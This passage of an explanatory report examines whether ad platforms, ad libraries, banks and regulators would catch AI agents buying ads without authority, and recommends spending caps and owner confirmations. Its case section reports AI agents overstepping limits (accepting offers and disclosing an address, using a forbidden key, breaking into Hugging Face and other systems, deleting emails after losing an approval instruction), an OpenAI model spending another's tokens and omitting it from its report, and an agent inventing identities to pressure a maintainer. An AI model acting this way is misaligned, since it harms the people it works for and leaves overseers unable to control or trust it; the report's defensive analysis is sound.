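For those cases, a platform would do better to look at what changed. A new payment method, a tenfold budget increase or a link to a website the shop has never advertised is unusual however quickly the change is made. Google's Security Agent, a tool that watches an advertiser's account, already flags changes that don't fit the account's history. It should work best for a business whose agent does roughly the same things each week, because a regular change, such as rebuilding the campaigns every Monday, will soon look normal.

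The platform's response matters as much as the warning. It could hold the unusual change and ask the owner about it, which would delay an honest shop by a few hours. If it closes the account, the shop can lose its campaigns and its records of past customers. Advertisers can ask Meta to review a restriction, but TNW (2026) reported that for millions of users the appeal is automated too. Owners who fear losing their accounts also have less reason to tell the platform that an agent did something odd.

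### Searching an ad library

People outside the account can't see its budget or its change history, but they can look up many of its ads. Meta's Ad Library shows them under the name of the Facebook page or Instagram account that ran them. An ordinary ad shown only in the United States disappears from the library when it stops running, so an unauthorised campaign that ran for a single night might not be there the next day. Ads shown in the European Union stay in the library for a year after they last ran, with a record of who paid for them and how many people they reached.

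Google opened its Ads Transparency Center in 2023. It shows ads from Search, YouTube and other websites, grouped by advertiser. Google has verified most of its advertisers, so the advertiser name listed there is usually more reliable than the name of a Facebook page.

For harmless-looking ads, these libraries are probably most useful to the advertiser herself. The candle shop's owner can search for her own shop once a week and look for anything she doesn't recognise. This is free, takes a minute or two, and doesn't depend on her agent's reports. She would miss any ads charged to her account that ran under another page's name.

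Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets a minimum standard for these libraries. The largest platforms must keep a searchable public record of each ad while it runs and for a year afterwards. The record must include the ad's content, the dates it ran, the person or company it promoted, whoever paid for it, if different, the main targeting settings, and the number of people it reached. Researchers must also be able to search these records with their own software.

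If a platform removes an ad because it was illegal or broke the platform's rules, the law requires the library to leave out the content and the names and give the reason for removal instead. This keeps harmful material out of a public archive, but it also means researchers can learn less about a scam ad than about a legitimate one.

Personalised ads are harder to check because one campaign can run in more than a thousand versions. Both companies' libraries can group several versions under one entry. Article 39 requires libraries to include the ad's content but doesn't specify how to record an ad that differs for each viewer. Someone who finds the shop's entry might therefore not see the version with the false discount.

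Nothing on the Article 39 list would show that an AI agent bought the ad. The platform has to name who benefits and who pays, and with all three kinds of agent, both could be the candle shop. It doesn't have to name the software that created the campaign, even though Meta's log has a field for the application. Adding that field to the public record would be a small change. It wouldn't show whether the owner approved, but researchers could count the ads from each agent and investigate any agent whose ads kept drawing complaints.

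Enforcement has so far concentrated on more basic faults. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including an ad library that lacked important information, such as what an ad contained and who had paid for it. The Commission also objected to features that made the library slow and awkward to use. In the same month it accepted binding promises from TikTok to show ads as they appear to users, including their links, and to update its library within 24 hours. With slower updates, a one-night campaign could end before outsiders could find it in the library.

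### Removing ads from the searches that regulators use

A library can also mislead the people who rely on it. When regulators in Japan became concerned about scam ads, Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people were searching for in the Ad Library, according to the internal documents that Reuters used for its reporting on verification. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the purpose as making such ads harder for regulators and journalists to find. Meta later used the approach in other countries.

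Stone replied that Meta removed these ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so people saw fewer scams. That is a fair point, but the deletions also made the searches a poor guide to how many scam ads remained. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the same searches find nothing while 95% of the scam ads are still running. A regulator who repeats the searches each month would conclude that the problem had gone.

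Meta would have no reason to delete a harmless candle ad in this way, so the practice wouldn't directly hide most unauthorised campaigns. But it makes Meta's claims about how well its own checks work harder to judge. A regulator could get a more accurate answer from a random sample of all the ads that ran, including those Meta has since removed. The regulator would have to get that sample from Meta's own records, because the public library leaves out the content of removed ads.

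## Testing the checks against three kinds of AI agent

Nobody seems to have publicly reported an AI agent buying ads without anyone's authority. Four searches of news sites and the wider web in late 2026 found no such case, but they didn't cover specialist databases of AI incidents, so they may have missed one. An agent that passed for an ordinary advertiser would also be unlikely to make the news.

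### The nearest cases

The closest case in advertising comes from an anonymous executive interviewed in Digiday's *‘We got scared’*. The executive's company built an agent on GPT-4 that read clients' orders, set up campaigns and started them. The company tried it on a handful of real campaigns without telling the clients. The agent spent a few thousand dollars in one go, and after two days the company shut it down, afraid that it might add a zero to a budget overnight. The agent was doing what the company had asked, so it was authorised, even though the clients didn't know about it.

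More evidence of agents exceeding their authority comes from other kinds of work. Matt Robb, a YouTuber, let Meta's Muse agent manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. It accepted a low offer, gave out his address and told the buyer he was at home when he wasn't, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. Robb found out late that night. The software company Improvado says its own agents ran up a $1,768 bill in one night using an access key they had been instructed not to touch, and that no alert fired.

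Newer models have this problem too. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

An agent without an accountable owner would also need money, and one OpenAI model has spent money that wasn't its to use. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a test on 26 June in which the model needed tokens to pay the fees on a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Nobody had given it any, so it found and spent someone else's. The tokens had almost no cash value, but the model left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it in an audit 91 days later.

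In several other tests in 2026, agents acted on real systems outside the test:

- Roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.
- Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, PBS reported.
- A Meta model got into another company's systems after a testing firm had connected it to the internet by mistake, as Tom's Guide also reported.
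- An agent tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, invented identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, according to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026.

None of these agents bought an ad. They were in security tests, which are very different from running a candle shop's ad account, though MediaPost's *OpenAI Rogue Models Should Send Warning To Ad Industry* (2026) treated the Hugging Face break-in as a warning to advertisers. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off filters against misuse. It found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and says it can't yet tell how likely they are in other settings.

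*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 if somebody applied it. But the list can only include incidents that someone caught, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe ones that companies missed or didn't report.

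An agent could therefore realistically exceed its authority in an ad account, and this has probably already happened on a small scale. An agent without an accountable owner is still hypothetical. Models under test have used other people's tokens and invented identities, but nobody has reported an agent combining these to advertise. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its agents' hacking abilities soon. This makes the hypothetical case harder to dismiss, because an AI company can't monitor a model that someone runs on their own computers.

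### Would its ads be unusually persuasive?

An unauthorised campaign would do more harm if AI could write ads that were hard to resist. The best recent evidence on AI persuasion comes from conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

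In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. An ad has room for only a headline and a few lines, so most of this advantage disappears. The participants were also paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas most people scroll past an ad in seconds. Even in these favourable conditions, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again after five to ten months.

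Meta's experiment with AdLlama is a better guide to ads, and its 6.7% gain in click-through rate is far smaller than a threefold increase. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that a message's reach usually varies far more than its persuasiveness. An agent could therefore probably achieve more with a larger budget than with better wording, and a larger budget is easier for an owner to spot.

The findings apply more directly if an ad opens a chat with an AI, because the viewer can then have a long exchange with it, as people in the study did. They may also apply when an agent asks its owner for approval. An agent that proposes spending $500 a day can give her twenty reasons in a second, and people in the study were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Nobody has tested this with ad budgets, but the owner has reason to check the figures in Ads Manager before she reads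 the agent's case for changing the budget.

### Three agents and nine checks

*I Let Claude Code Autonomously Run Ads for a Month* describes a real case of an authorised agent. In January 2026, Liapakis gave the agent $1,500 and full control of a Meta ad account to find subscribers for a newsletter. Over 31 days, it made about 50 ads and spent $1,493, while he worked on the project for about two minutes a day. He doesn't mention any objection from Meta.

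The agent paid $6.14 for each sign-up, against a target of $2.50. It didn't check who was signing up until day 16, when it found cleaning companies and recruitment agencies among the subscribers to a newsletter for marketers. There was no reason for the platform's checks to flag either problem, because an authorised agent is allowed to perform poorly.

The table applies every check to the candle shop's three agents. The authorised agent pauses two ads. The agent exceeding its authority raises the budget tenfold and advertises a false discount. The agent without an accountable owner spends $20 a day from the forgotten account on harmless ads for a service of its own. The answers are judgements based on how each check works, not measured rates.

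| Check | Authorised agent | Agent exceeding its authority | Agent without an accountable owner | Did automation change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person sets up or approves the campaign | Passes | Caught if the owner reads the request | Missed; nobody is looking | Yes, weaker: fewer settings to see and more approval by habit |
| Owner's rules for the agent | Passes if the rules allow it | Budget caught; discount probably missed | Missed; nobody wrote any rules | Yes, stronger: this check is new |
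| Advertiser verification | Passes | Missed; the owner is genuine | Missed in the old account; a strong barrier to opening a new one, where required | Hardly |
| Bank or card company | Passes | Budget caught if it hits a card limit; discount missed | Caught if the card has expired; otherwise probably missed | Hardly |
| Ad review | Passes | Budget missed; discount caught only if it contradicts the shop's page | Missed; the ads break no rule | Faster, but no better at judging authority |
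| Spending limits and alerts | Passes | Budget caught; discount missed | Missed unless an old limit still applies | Slightly weaker: normal spending varies more |
| Reports and change history | Passes | Caught if the owner reads them | Recorded, but nobody reads the record | Mixed: more detail, and too many entries |
| Platform's monitoring of behaviour | Possible false alarm | Budget may be caught; discount probably missed | May be caught, because a dormant account has started spending | Weaker: speed and night-time work are now normal |
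| Ad library, viewers and regulators | Passes | Discount may be caught when customers ask for it | Probably missed; outsiders can't tell who wanted the ads | Weaker: one campaign can have many versions |

Several checks can catch the agent's tenfold budget, and most of them don't require anyone to read an ad. Its false discount is harder to catch because someone has to notice the wording, and the first to notice may be a customer asking for 20% off.

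Even the budget jump may look like another fault at Meta. A report in the AI Incident Database describes marketers whose Advantage+ campaigns kept exceeding their budget caps for weeks.

Nearly all the owner's checks fail for the forgotten account because she isn't watching it. Automation can't have weakened them much, because they would have missed a human intruder too. The platform has the best chance of catching the agent, since it can see that the account has started spending again after years of inactivity.

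### How much does it matter if two checks get weaker?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 unauthorised campaigns each have to pass four checks. A person setting up or approving the campaign catches 30%, identity and payment checks catch 50%, ad review catches 40%, and a person reading the reports catches 30%. If the checks are independent, so that missing a campaign at one check doesn't make a miss at the next more likely, the share that gets through is:

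70% × 50% × 60% × 70% = 14.7%

Together, the checks catch about 85%. Now suppose that automation cuts the first check to 5% and the last to 10%:

95% × 50% × 60% × 90% = 25.7%

The total falls to 74%, and the number of campaigns that get through rises by three quarters, from 147 to about 257.

Suppose instead that the identity and payment checks catch every campaign that any of the other checks would have caught. The checks then catch 50% of campaigns in total both before and after automation, so weakening the two human checks makes no difference.

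The truth probably lies between these extremes. The checks look at different things, such as a passport, a headline or a bill, so they won't all catch the same campaigns. But a harmless ad from a real business is hard for several of them to catch. The two human checks, approving the campaign and reading the report, may also fail together, because in a small shop one person does both. If she has handed the account to an agent and gone on holiday, she does neither.

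Suppose half of the 1,000 campaigns are obviously wrong and half look harmless. The average for each check is the same as before.

| Check | Obvious campaigns caught | Harmless-looking campaigns caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup or approval, before automation | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Setup or approval, after automation | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| Identity and payment | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Ad review | 70% | 10% | 40% |
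| Reading reports, before automation | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Reading reports, after automation | 18% | 2% | 10% |

If the checks are independent within each half, they catch 70% of all campaigns before automation and 63% after it. They still catch about 96% of the obvious campaigns, but the share of harmless-looking ones they catch falls from 42% to 30%.

A fifth check could catch 40% of all campaigns and still add little to the total caught. If it catches 80% of the obvious campaigns and none of the harmless-looking ones, the total rises from 63% to 65%, because the other checks already catch most of the obvious ones. If it instead catches 80% of the harmless-looking campaigns and none of the obvious ones, the total rises to 91%. To catch unauthorised agents, a platform should therefore add a check on what the owner wanted before it adds another check on what the ad says.

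### Reasons to worry less

Human fraudsters already get past the checks in enormous numbers. Meta itself estimated that people saw high-risk scam ads 15 billion times a day, and an agent advertising a harmless service hardly matters by comparison. Platforms therefore have good reason to put most of their effort into fraud, but the comparison is a poor reason to trust the checks, because it depends on their being weak. Fraud also leaves victims who complain and involves a person whom the police may be able to arrest, whereas an agent buying harmless ads may leave nobody with a reason to complain except whoever pays the bill.

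Ads also cost money, which makes them a poor choice for an agent that wants to reach people unnoticed. Even $20 a day comes to $600 a month, and somebody will probably notice the charges eventually. This is the strongest of the reassuring arguments, but if $20 of ads brings in $25 of profit, the agent needs only enough money to start. The bank may not object to the charges. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter of the identity company Nametag says that banks hold customers responsible for purchases by an AI they have authorised. The article names American Express as the only credit card provider that offers protection against an agent's mistaken purchases.

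Ads are public too, so an agent can't hide them completely, but strangers still can't tell whether the candle shop wanted them.

Defenders of official connections point out that these connections leave better records than a person clicking around Ads Manager. The advertising technology company PubMatic records the time and details of each change an agent makes, according to Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging*. Klaudia Smykowska of the agency Rise, which has tested the log with a supermarket client, says she can ask why the agent made a change and reconstruct what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also recommends looking at an agent's written reasoning, which can reveal a plan to cheat. It warns that penalising a model for such reasoning may teach it to hide its intentions.

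These records help a great deal once someone suspects a problem, but they don't guarantee that anyone will look. OpenAI had logs of its model's unauthorised spending for three months before it found the incident. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also took months to discover or disclose two other incidents that it rated "critical". A candle shop is unlikely to audit its agent more carefully than OpenAI does. Larger companies may not either, since Digiday cites a Gartner survey in which 56% of companies were introducing AI tools without clear policies on their use.

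A payment record has a similar limit. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that when a transaction is disputed, Google's Agent Payments Protocol can show what information each party saw, but it doesn't help when an agent buys something its owner didn't approve.

### What an owner should fix first

The most effective fix for an owner is a spending limit that her agent can't change, such as a separate card or a bank account with a small balance. It limits the loss whatever the cause, even while she is asleep. Telling the agent to stay within $50 a day is much weaker, as Brinsa (2026) argues in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*. Bayer, a large advertiser, also caps what its buying agents can spend, though mainly to stop them relying too heavily on familiar data suppliers, according to Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails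 as AI agents reshape programmatic buying*.

Next, she should close ad accounts she no longer uses, remove their cards and disconnect old agents. This probably takes an hour, and it is the only fix she can make herself that deals directly with the forgotten account.

After that, she should require a person to start each campaign and approve any price or discount. The platform's settings should enforce this, because an agent can lose an instruction. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, a Meta executive named Yue told an agent to wait for her approval before touching her inbox. The inbox was so large that the software condensed its working notes and dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails.

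The last check is a weekly look at her bank statement and her own ads in the ad library. It could catch the false discount, which a spending limit can't, but only if she remembers to do it.

### What a platform should fix first

The most useful step a platform could take is to ask the account's owner to confirm a few unusual changes before they take effect, such as a tenfold budget increase, a link to a new website, or any spending from an account that has been idle for years. The request should go to a phone or another channel that the agent can't answer. This step could catch both kinds of unauthorised agent, and none of the other checks involve asking the owner whether they want the change. The requests have to be rare, or owners will approve them by habit.

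Verifying every advertiser before its first ad comes second, because it wouldn't catch an agent inside the candle shop's old account.

The list of permitted agents and their budgets, modelled on ads.txt, would come third. A listed agent could still invent a discount, so the platform should also show the owner every version of her ads and which software wrote each one, though this only works if she reads them.

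### What a regulator should fix first

A regulator's most effective step is to require verification of all advertisers, including the small, apparently low-risk ones that Meta's voluntary target leaves out. Taiwan's experience suggests that countries should do this together.

Regulators should then make platforms measure how many unauthorised campaigns they miss. A platform could recruit 100 willing businesses, have an agent start a harmless campaign in each one's account without telling the staff who manage the account, and count how many campaigns someone stops. If the checks caught 60, the true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. Even this imprecise estimate would be far better than the invented numbers above. Repeating the test with campaigns that people set up by hand would show how much automation had changed the result.

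Clearer rules on who pays would also help. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa expects responsibility to follow the people who gave an agent its instructions and authority. This gives the candle shop's owner a reason to limit her agent, but the platform has much less reason to question a jump to $500 a day because it collects the money. Regulators could require a refund when a platform lets through a change it should have held for confirmation. A refund rule ranks below verification and testing because it works only if someone notices the charge and claims the money back.
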